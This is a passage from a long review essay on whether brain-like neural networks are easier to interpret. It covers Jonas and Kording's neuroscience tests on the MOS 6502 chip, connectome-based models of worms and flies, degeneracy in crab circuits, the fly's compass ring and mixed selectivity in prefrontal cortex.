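Sparse wiring doesn't always make units more specialised. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2025) built networks that copy how each of a neuron's dendrites samples only some of its inputs. These networks matched or outperformed ordinary ones at classifying images, with far fewer parameters. But most of their units responded to several classes of image, while units in the ordinary networks tended to specialise in one. Chavlis and Poirazi suggest that this mixing probably explains the networks' efficiency.

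A unit that responds to several classes may still be interpretable. For example, one that detects sleeves would respond to shirts, coats and dresses. But the result is the opposite of what we would expect if more realistic neurons had simpler jobs. If mixing classes improves performance, designers who copy dendrites for efficiency will also have a reason to keep the mixing.

*Rethinking Intelligence* (Liu, 2026) makes interpretability part of its definition of a "brain-like neural network". The last of its four conditions is "high interpretability" in the network's structural evolution, data flow and information propagation. A human brain would probably not meet this definition. The paper's example, LuminaNet, starts with 12 clusters of neurons and adds, splits and connects clusters as it learns. One version ended with 106 clusters, 119 connections between them and 3,640 neurons. A person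 can draw this network and measure the strength of every connection, as with any artificial network.

### Whether the constraints need a biological reason

Sparse connections have the best evidence of the constraints tested so far, but the brain's sparsity is a poor argument for them. The human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, according to Kosowski and colleagues. That is only about 1 in 70 million of the possible connections between its neurons, so the brain is far sparser than OpenAI's models. But each neuron has more than 1,000 connections on average, and nobody can trace them all. A small share of nonzero weights is therefore not enough to make a network interpretable. The quotation-mark circuit was readable because its parts had few connections in absolute terms and each part turned out to have a clear function.

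The case for non-negative activity is different, since the argument about baselines begins with a fact about neurons. But engineers have long used units that output zero for negative sums, and they routinely penalise large weights because this helps networks generalise. Dorrell and colleagues mention both as standard equivalents. Many networks with both features are still hard to interpret, so the two together are not enough to make a network interpretable. The penalty on activity is less common in engineering and would be worth testing in larger models.

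Ordinary networks may also be more readable than most researchers had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) revisits InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had so many apparently mixed units that it helped convince the field of superposition. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret with later improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, found that ordinary neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

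Both works come from Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Their findings need not conflict with the 0.4% that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found for an ordinary model, because that figure is for single weights, and a neuron can have a clear role even if each of its many weights has too small an effect to describe. If Goodfire's findings hold up, changes that engineers introduced to help deep networks learn, without considering the brain or interpretability, made the image network readable.

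## Testing neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

Researchers tend to use the same few methods to interpret trained networks, whether or not the networks are brain-like. They record when each unit is active, switch units off, or look for patterns that many units share. Neuroscientists use these methods on brains, but they can't easily tell whether the results explain how a brain works, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with. Testing a method fairly requires ground truth, meaning known facts about how the system works.

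In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used an old computer chip as their ground truth, treating it as if it were an animal and applying standard neuroscience analyses to it. They modeled their paper on Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), a critique of molecular biology. As Jonas and Kording retell it, Lazebnik imagined biologists buying many identical radios, shooting metal particles at them from close range, and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. This would give them a list of important parts, but Lazebnik's test of understanding was harder because it required repairing a broken radio.

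### The chip and what there was to find

The MOS 6502 ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's game console. It has 3,510 transistors, each a switch that lets current flow between two terminals when the voltage on a third is high. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced every connection to make a wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording used this diagram in a simulator that gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. It produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, a more complete record than any neuroscientist has from a brain.

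For behaviours, they used three video games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody at the controls.

Engineering students learn a satisfying account of how such a chip works. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and carries it out. A decoder turns each instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the signals connect the registers (small stores that hold eight binary digits each) to an adder, and the chip stores the result.

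An engineer can explain the adder in the same way. Its basic part adds two binary digits to give a sum digit and a carry, so adding 1 and 1 gives a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. That part consists of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. A NAND gate is made of a few transistors. In the simplest design, two of them sit in a row between the output wire and the ground, so the output drops to 0 only when both conduct.

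Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead an investigator towards this description.

### Sorting the wiring

They began with the wiring diagram. In an earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they had written a program that sorts neurons into types. It assumes that the probability that two cells are connected depends on their types and the distance between them, and searches for the grouping that best fits the wiring. They had also tried it on the part of the chip that contains the X, Y and S registers.

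The program found groups that a chip designer would recognise. One group holds stored digits in time with the chip's clock. Two others consist mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controls when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires.

The abstract of the 2014 paper says that the method "automatically discovers the structure of a microprocessor". Three years later, Jonas and Kording called the same result "superficially impressive" but nowhere near an understanding of how the chip works. The later assessment seems fairer. They could say what each group did only because they had the original schematics, and they couldn't have learned from the program that one group stores digits. The chip also has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" reflect where a transistor sits in the circuit.

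### Breaking one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists have long studied which abilities animals and people lose after damage to part of the brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing each transistor permanently on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of breaking the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
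| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of the 186 were "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, that any program can use.

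The NAND gate shows how a general-purpose part can look specialised. If its first transistor is stuck on, the gate ignores its first input, so its output is wrong only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. If *Donkey Kong* produces that combination before its first frame and the other two games don't, breaking the transistor can stop only *Donkey Kong*. If none of the games produces it, the transistor will look unnecessary, though a fourth game might need it.

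### Recording the activity

Neuroscientists commonly describe a neuron by what makes it fire. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared every transistor's spike rate in *Space Invaders* with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows five of them, and Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. They suggest that the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. For example, if the game runs one routine while the screen is mostly dark, every transistor that switches often in that routine will appear tuned to dark pixels.

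They then looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs were at best very weakly correlated, yet the number of transistors switched on at once did not follow the pattern expected of independent transistors. Weak correlations can add up to a large effect when there are many units. If each of 64 units had a correlation of 0.05 with every other, the variance in the number active at once would be 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times what it would be if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and coordinated group activity in real neurons, and often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact. It can't be a very specific clue, because the chip's transistors produce similar statistics while interacting in a very simple way.

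Brain scanners and some electrodes measure the average activity of many neurons in a region. Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors to get a similar signal. Each region had its own rhythms, and slow rhythms were stronger than fast ones, in roughly the proportions that researchers often take as a sign that a brain is operating near the boundary between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are a by-product of the computation and reveal little about how information flows.

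The researchers used Granger causality to find out which regions of the chip affect which others. This method predicts region Y's activity from Y's past alone, and then from the pasts of both Y and region X. If adding X improves the prediction, the method identifies X as an influence on Y. It correctly identified the decoder's effect on the status bits (which record facts about recent results) and the registers' effect on the accumulator (which collects the results of arithmetic). But during *Donkey Kong* it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and during *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's obvious effect on the registers.

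A shared cause can create a false link between two regions. If the clock affects region X after one step and region Y after two, the past of X helps predict Y, even though changing X would not change Y.

The last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, was applied to all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximates each transistor's activity by adding together different amounts of a few shared signals, none of which goes below zero. Jonas and Kording used six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

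These are real but fairly small discoveries about the chip. An investigator would learn that the chip has a clock and uses a memory, but not what it calculates with the memory's contents. It would also have been much harder to tell what the six represented without the list of 25 known signals.

### What the result means

Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods could not explain the chip, even with unlimited data. They write that the problem is the approaches neuroscientists "are currently taking", which leaves open whether other methods could explain the chip from the same data.

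They also knew the chip in advance, and they ran every analysis and judged its results themselves rather than giving the recordings to neuroscientists who had never studied a processor. The study is therefore better evidence of what the methods produce by themselves than of how much a skilled investigator could learn by using the results to form and test guesses.

### Whether a chip is a fair substitute for a brain

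Many neuroscientists objected to the comparison. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called it "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and their connections change as they learn. Brains also evolved, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Sejnowski saw no reason to expect methods for understanding one to work on the other.

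Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from processors to brains requires caution, but they argue mainly that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. The chip does exactly the same thing every time, and it has only one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Jonas added in *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), an online question-and-answer session with Kording, that recovery after damage is probably the biggest problem in interpreting lesion experiments on complex animals, and the chip has no equivalent.

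This answer is good but incomplete, because a method can depend on a property that brains have and chips lack. For instance, averaging a region's activity makes more sense if neighbouring cells do similar jobs. Jonas and Kording reply that brain regions are much less uniform than the method assumes. Testing that claim requires evidence from brains, which their experiment doesn't provide.

Brains and microprocessors may also differ in how much they depend on software. SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), a blog post, argues that breaking a transistor to see whether *Donkey Kong* still runs confuses the program with the general-purpose chip that runs it. According to the post, it would be better to test whether the damaged chip could still add, compare numbers or retrieve something from memory. The blogger adds that damage to a particular brain region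 very often removes a particular ability, which suggests that more of the brain's functions are built into its hardware.

The best objection to the experiment with broken transistors is probably that testing the chip's basic operations would have been more informative, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. But they point out that knowing where a function is located is only a first step. Even if breaking one area always stopped the chip from adding, this would show where the adder was but not how it adds.

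A commenter on the blog post suggested that a neural network that recognises cats would be a fairer comparison. When an ordinary computer runs such a network, a single transistor may help to simulate every unit, so an investigator should remove units from the network rather than transistors from the computer. Researchers who study AI systems usually do this, so they avoid confusing the two levels.

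### Better experiments and better tasks

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News. In their view, good neuroscientists don't apply a method mechanically and call the output an explanation. Jonas and Kording do describe their use of the methods as "naïve", and chose tools that graduate students learn in standard courses.

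However, some researchers do seem to hold the view described as a straw man. In the online session, Kording said that statisticians who work on methods such as Granger causality know that these don't identify real causes, but that every experimentalist he had discussed them with wanted to interpret the results causally. Jonas said that many colleagues agreed with the criticism of every method except their own.

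A more constructive objection is that neuroscientists can design targeted experiments. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how this might work on the chip. An investigator would control the inputs of a single transistor to learn that it is a switch, do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then move on to larger circuits.

An investigator can work out what a circuit with two input wires and two output wires does by testing all four possible inputs: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 1 and 1. If the first output gives 0, 1, 1, 0 and the second gives 0, 0, 0, 1, anyone who knows binary arithmetic can see that the circuit adds two digits and produces a carry.

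This would probably work much better than the methods that Jonas and Kording tried, but the investigator has to know which transistors belong together. The chip has about 6.2 million possible pairs of transistors and far more groups of ten. The wiring diagram and the chip's modular design help narrow the choice. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows whether the brain has a comparable hierarchy of modules.

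Starting a game is also a poor task for isolating one function, since it uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording agree that breaking transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They chose not to write a program for that because neuroscientists can't load a program into an animal. Even the simple tasks that neuroscientists give to animals involve attention, perception and movement together. The simulator also ran too slowly for anyone to play the games for long, and it had no working joystick.

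### A method trained on the chip itself

Kording later returned to the chip with a better method for finding causes, described in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022). Wang and Kording first changed the state of one transistor at a time and recorded which others behaved differently during the next half-cycle of the clock, which gave them a list of true causes and effects. They then trained a neural network to recognise a causal pair from recordings of two transistors made without changing either one. They trained it on half of the transistors during *Donkey Kong* and tested it on the other half, using different stretches of time.

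Causal pairs are rare (only about 300 of 36,000 in the first stretch of *Donkey Kong*), so Wang and Kording used a score that rewards a method for ranking them at the top of its list. At each causal pair in the list, they calculate what share of the pairs up to and including that pair are causal, and then they average these shares. If there were only two causal pairs and a method ranked them first and fourth, its score would be the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75.

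| Game | Correlation | Granger causality | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Donkey Kong* | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| *Pitfall* | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| *Space Invaders* | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The trained network did far better than the standard methods, even on the two games left out of its training. The recordings therefore contained more information about causes than Granger causality could extract, so its failure in 2017 was partly due to the method itself.

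This is a long way from explaining the chip. The method recovers pairs of transistors, and someone would still have to assemble the pairs into registers and adders and work out what those are for. It also needs a large set of correct answers to learn from, which Wang and Kording could get because they could change any transistor.

Their measurements also show that a wiring diagram gives an incomplete picture of causes, because which parts influence each other depends on what the chip is doing at the time. Transistor 134 has connections, but when they changed it, no other transistor responded at that moment. Changing transistor 452 affected very few transistors at two moments, but at a later one it affected a large part of the chip, because transistor 452 acts on a transistor attached to a clock wire.

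*The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the simulated chip among the datasets for testing methods that look for causes. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) tries to define success more precisely by requiring a short summary that is faithful to how the circuit computes and shows someone how to change the circuit's behaviour with the smallest possible intervention. This is close to Lazebnik's test of repairing the radio, which neither a tuning curve nor a list of rhythms would pass.

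### Full access to a brain-like AI

The owner of a liquid network or a cortical model can usually see everything in it, as Jonas and Kording could with the chip. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies their result to AI and argues that a complete wiring diagram shows which parts of a system can influence each other, but not what the system computes. Complete recordings don't show that either. Anyone can predict the chip's behaviour perfectly by running the simulator, but someone who can only run it doesn't know which part to change when a program gives the wrong answer.

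The chip should also have been an easy case, because its designers built it from parts with distinct functions. Training doesn't guarantee that a neural network will have such parts. A method that fails on the chip could still work on a network that happens to suit it, but its users need to show that it does.

This matters for the 19-neuron driving controller because its designers analyzed it with two methods of the kind that gave misleading results on the chip. Their activity maps are essentially tuning curves, with bends in the road instead of bright pixels. Their finding that most of the cells follow one shared pattern resembles the discovery of the chip's clock. The shared pattern is real, but it doesn't explain how the controller calculates a steering angle.

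Engineers understand the 6502 because they have its schematics, which identify the parts and their functions. The designers of Monty and Spaun have something similar, but the developers of a network that learned its own representations have only its connections and recordings of its activity.

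## What neuroscience has and has not explained in real nervous systems

Nobody has schematics for an animal like the ones engineers have for a chip. Even so, neuroscientists have explained parts of some nervous systems well, though they still struggle to explain other systems that look simpler.

### One rhythm from many circuits

The crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles, has 26 neurons, according to *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*. About a third of them produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in that order. Neuroscientists know the connections and broadly how the rhythm arises. A pacemaker group, which includes the PD neurons, fires bursts on its own and inhibits the LP and PY neurons, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition ends, normally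 LP first.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the parts of this circuit must be tuned. They simulated the lobster's version with three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths and each neuron one of five or six sets of properties, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations. They then compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as cycle length.

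In total, 452,516 models, or 2.2%, fell within the normal range on all 15 features. These models included every combination of model neurons and every tested strength of every synapse, except the synapse from LP to PY, which was almost always weak.

Different sets of parts in a nervous system can produce the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. As a simplified example, suppose a cell's response is the strength of its incoming synapse multiplied by the cell's excitability. One animal has values of 10 and 3, another has 3 and 10, and both get a response of 30. An investigator who measures only the synapses would wrongly expect the animals to behave differently. Averaging the two animals gives values of 6.5 and 6.5 and a response of about 42, which describes neither of them. If a hormone adds 5 to the synapse's strength in each animal, the responses become 45 and 80, so the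 animals no longer respond alike.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues noted that real circuits must also work under many chemical conditions, which could rule out some of their models. Measurements from animals support a milder version of the result. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important parameters vary two- to sixfold between animals, whereas synapse strengths in the successful models varied about a hundredfold. The crabs' rhythms all withstood large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity. Only extreme changes made the rhythms crash, and the crashes revealed the differences between animals.

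Pacemaking and rebound account for the rhythm whatever the exact parameter values, so the general explanation survives degeneracy, but degeneracy limits what it can predict about one animal. Prinz and colleagues could trace the fault in some of the failed models to the synapses. In one case, PY fired before LP because LP received its inhibition mainly through a slow synapse and PY through a fast one. But five of their models had identical synapses and very different rhythms because their neurons differed.

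### The worm and its missing signals

The original wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans* had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, as *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* points out. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how strong a connection is, and often doesn't show whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these properties directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron at a time and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head.

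A signal passed reliably in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, though many such pairs showed no signal at all. Pairs that a wiring-based simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to do so, but overall the simulation predicted the size of responses less accurately than guessing the average every time.

Agreement remained poor even after Randi and colleagues fitted the simulation's connection strengths and signs to their own measurements, in case the original values were wrong. They did not add any connections.

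Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also release neuropeptides, chemicals that drift to other cells without passing through a synapse. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three kinds of neuron that the simulation predicted would stay silent. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or vanished. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that probably communicate only this way. Neuropeptides can also reverse the apparent effect of a synapse. The sensory neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but a neuropeptide makes it excite AIY instead.

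The mutants matched the wiring better than normal worms did, but still poorly, so neuropeptides can't fully explain the mismatch. The experiment was also limited because the engineered worms moved at a fifth of normal speed or less, and the strict statistical test will have missed some real connections. Errors in the simulation's other assumptions could also make the wiring look less informative than it is, though they can't explain why RID's signals reach cells it isn't directly connected to.

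Worm models in 2026 each cover part of the animal. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm, which joins a detailed neural simulation to a simulated body, as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a complete digital worm. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) reports that neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, but not its behaviour. The model in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) can predict a worm's movements from recordings that weren't used to train it. To do this, it treats the neurons as independent of one another once the behaviour is known. That assumption is reasonable for prediction, but it leaves out how the neurons influence each other, which is what someone studying the wiring wants to know.

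### What the fly's wiring predicted correctly

The fruit fly has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, and researchers have predicted much more from its wiring. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult brain. Every model neuron follows the same rule. Incoming spikes raise or lower its voltage in proportion to the number of synapses, and it fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others depends on which neurotransmitter it is predicted to release. The model's only free parameter is the strength of a single synapse.

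Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons caused the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) to fire. With the connection strengths shuffled, that motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

They then activated 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the proboscis lift, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would have no effect, 4 made the proboscis lift. The model was therefore right for about 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right for 87%. Better evidence for the model is that it identified 10 of the 14 types that worked, with one false positive.

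Two further predictions were harder to guess. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was very strong, and experiments confirmed both parts. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly. A person looking only at the direct connections would probably have got this wrong, because three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect in the simulation.

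Of the 164 predictions tested, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% excluding the proboscis test. The failures can be explained too. The model was wrong about a neuron called Phantom, which makes the proboscis lift, probably by inhibiting a cell that inhibits others. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model was also wrong about a neuron that appears to depend on neuropeptides, as RID does in the worm.

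In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They fixed the wiring of 45,669 neurons and used backpropagation to train the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses until the network could estimate motion in video clips. They used no recordings of neural activity.

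Some fly neurons respond more strongly when light increases, and others when it decreases. The typical prediction across 50 trained models was correct for all 32 neuron types whose preferred change was already known from experiments. The models also predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion.

The best models show how a T4 cell in the fly's visual system detects the direction of motion. A cell that responds most to upward motion receives fast excitation from one point in the visual field and delayed inhibition from a point just above it. A bright edge moving up reaches the excitatory point first, and the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, but because of the delay, it arrives at about the same time as the excitation and largely cancels it. This agrees with recordings from real flies.

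### What the fly's wiring leaves open

Not all of the 50 trained models worked this way. In some, the same T4 cell preferred downward motion, because two of its input cells had swapped their preferences for light and dark. These models had the same wiring and did the task nearly as well, with an average error of 5.316 against 5.297. But a single measurement showing that the real cell prefers upward motion rules out every model except those with the correct preferences in both input cells.

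Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in general. Suppose a signal travels around a loop of neurons, and each trip multiplies it by 0.9. After ten trips, only 35% of it is left. If the neurons are slightly more excitable and the factor is 1.1, the signal grows to 259% of its original size. The wiring is identical in both cases, but the signal dies out in the first and keeps growing in the second. Recording one neuron in the loop would show which was happening. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* reports that theoretical work has found something similar in larger networks, where the wiring often allows many kinds of activity but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can settle which one occurs.

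Researchers have also used such models to argue that the fly's exact wiring is good for a certain task, because scrambled wiring does worse. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Yeyuan Liu (2026) found that some of these arguments depend on how modellers set the unmeasured properties. Modellers often adjust these settings until the real wiring works, then apply them unchanged to the scrambled version. For example, a mirror image of the fly's visual system can do almost as well as the original when it has its own settings, but with the original's settings it did worse than a scrambled system in all 50 trained models.

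Liu also tested a model of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. With the real wiring in one part, the model was more accurate by 0.09 than with that part shuffled, even when each version had its own settings. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with independent data, the real wiring was less accurate by 0.09. The model with real wiring couldn't learn at all when its most important setting had the value that brain imaging suggests. Flies can learn, so the model must be wrong. Other claims held up in every test, including that separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment help learning.

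*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in the fly larva, almost any network with the same number and strength of connections per neuron would amplify signals about as much overall, but the exact wiring determines where a particular input goes. This fits the successes of Shiu and colleagues, who mostly asked which neurons a taste or touch would reach.

### The fly's compass

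One circuit in the fly's brain is very easy to interpret. Seelig and Jayaraman showed in 2015 that a ring of neurons contains a single bump of activity, which moves around the ring as the fly turns and tracks its heading like a compass needle.

A ring of eight cells is enough to show how the bump can hold its position. At each step, every cell keeps its current activity, adds half the activity of each neighbour, and subtracts a quarter of the total for the whole ring. Any negative result becomes zero. Suppose the cells start at:

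0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0

The total is 4, so every cell loses 1. The cell at the peak gets 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the cells beside it each get 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The next cells out get 0 + 0.5 − 1, which becomes 0. The pattern therefore stays the same, wherever it is on the ring. If a second bump half as strong appears on the opposite side, the total rises to 6 and every cell loses 1.5. This removes the weaker bump in one step, while the stronger one remains.

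A second set of neurons moves the bump. Some pass activity one place clockwise and others one place anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one group becomes more active than the other, and the pattern shifts to 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0. Visual landmarks correct the errors that build up in the bump's position. *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* (Garner, Kind et al., 2024) used the wiring to predict which visual features the fly uses to navigate.

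Kim and colleagues tested this account in 2017 by using light to create an artificial bump at a new position. The original bump disappeared and the circuit maintained the new one, as expected if the cells compete. The wiring is also consistent with this account. In Liu's tests, a bump lasted only with the real circuit's arrangement of connections, regardless of how the other properties were set.

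Several things made this circuit unusually easy to understand. It represents one quantity, which experimenters can measure independently by watching the fly. Neighbouring positions on the ring stand for neighbouring directions, so experimenters can infer the code from the layout of the tissue. Theorists had also proposed such ring networks long before anyone saw one in a fly, which gave experimenters a specific mechanism to test. Experimenters still have to calibrate the compass for each fly, since the same place on the ring can stand for different directions in different flies.

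### Why cortical neurons mix their signals

In the prefrontal cortex, which primates use for planning and following rules, many neurons have mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that this mixing helps the brain perform complex tasks. The benefit comes from *nonlinear* mixing, in which a cell's response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts.

Suppose a monkey sees picture A or B. Under rule 1, it should look right only for B, and under rule 2, only for A. This is an XOR problem. One cell is active for picture B and another for rule 2. A downstream neuron has to signal "look right" by adding up its inputs with fixed weights and firing if the sum exceeds a threshold.

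A neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold can't detect when exactly one of two cells is active if those cells are its only inputs. It must stay silent when both are inactive, so the threshold can't be negative. It must fire when either one is active alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the neuron wrongly fires when both cells are active. Adding an input cell that simply sums the two signals doesn't help, because a weighted sum that includes it is still a weighted sum of the original two.

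A cell that fires only for picture B under rule 2 solves the problem:

| Picture and rule | Picture cell | Rule cell | Mixed cell | Picture + rule − 2 × mixed | Look right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rule 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B, rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A, rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B, rule 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four situations. A downstream neuron can learn 14 of them from the two pure cells, and all 16 once it has the mixed cell. An animal with many such cells can therefore learn a new rule by changing only the final weights.

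The mixed cell is hard to interpret, though. An investigator who knew about the pictures but not the rules would see it respond to picture B on some trials and not on others, and might dismiss it as noisy. Investigators have to think of the right variables before they can read the whole group of cells.

It is not clear how common this kind of mixing is. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) describes prefrontal responses as very diverse and often dependent on complex nonlinear combinations. By contrast, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in the two areas it compared. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found mixed neurons alongside others that responded only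 to a number or only to the monkey's decision. Some of the cortex may therefore be easier to interpret than the theory suggests.

### What helps an investigator and what gets in the way

The number of neurons in a nervous system is a poor guide to how well people understand it. Models based on wiring have predicted the fly's motion detectors better than the worm's nervous system, even though the motion detectors involve about 150 times as many neurons as the whole worm has.

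Repetition is probably a large part of the reason. The fly's visual system repeats much the same circuit in hundreds of columns, one for each small part of the visual field. Lappalainen and colleagues could therefore assume that all neurons of one type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. This assumption works only if the neurons are grouped into the right types. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one, and likewise those of T5, did not worsen the predictions, but merging all the excitatory types into one made them as poor as those of a model with random properties.

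Sparse wiring helps for a similar reason. In a test on artificial networks, Lappalainen and colleagues hid the connection strengths and tried to recover each neuron's activity from the wiring and the task. The typical correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. But with rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity, so sparsity matters mainly when the strengths are unknown.

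Circuits are also easier to understand when they have little effect on one another. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* estimates from the wiring that small, independent groups of neurons best describe the fly brain's activity, and that stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. Researchers could then study one group at a time, although nobody has yet confirmed the estimate by experiment across the whole brain.

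The features that make a nervous system hard to understand are often useful to the animal. Neuropeptides let a neuron affect cells it isn't connected to, degeneracy lets animals with different parts produce the same working rhythm, and nonlinear mixing makes it easier to learn new rules. A designer who copies the brain to improve performance may therefore also copy features that make it hard to understand. The features that make it easier to understand, such as repeated parts and a layout that follows the quantity being represented, are ones an engineer might choose anyway. The worm-inspired driving controller has random connections and lacks both of these features.

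## What becomes easier when the brain-like system is software

A liquid network or a cortical model is a program, so its developers can copy it, pause it, record everything in it and change any part of it, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. A supporter of brain-like AI can therefore reply that slow progress in understanding real nervous systems is poor evidence about machines.

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed ways in which artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and read the strength and sign of each connection. They can also edit the network easily. In one experiment, researchers removed trees from generated images by switching off units. Different laboratories can also study the same unit. Olah's collaborators all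 know unit 447 in one layer of the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron has to look for a similar one in another animal.

Olah also describes feature visualisation, which starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it to make a unit more active. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit responds to more than fur. This method could show whether interneuron 1 in the driving controller responds to left bends or to the trees beside them, but it would have to generate a short video because the cell's activity also depends on earlier input.

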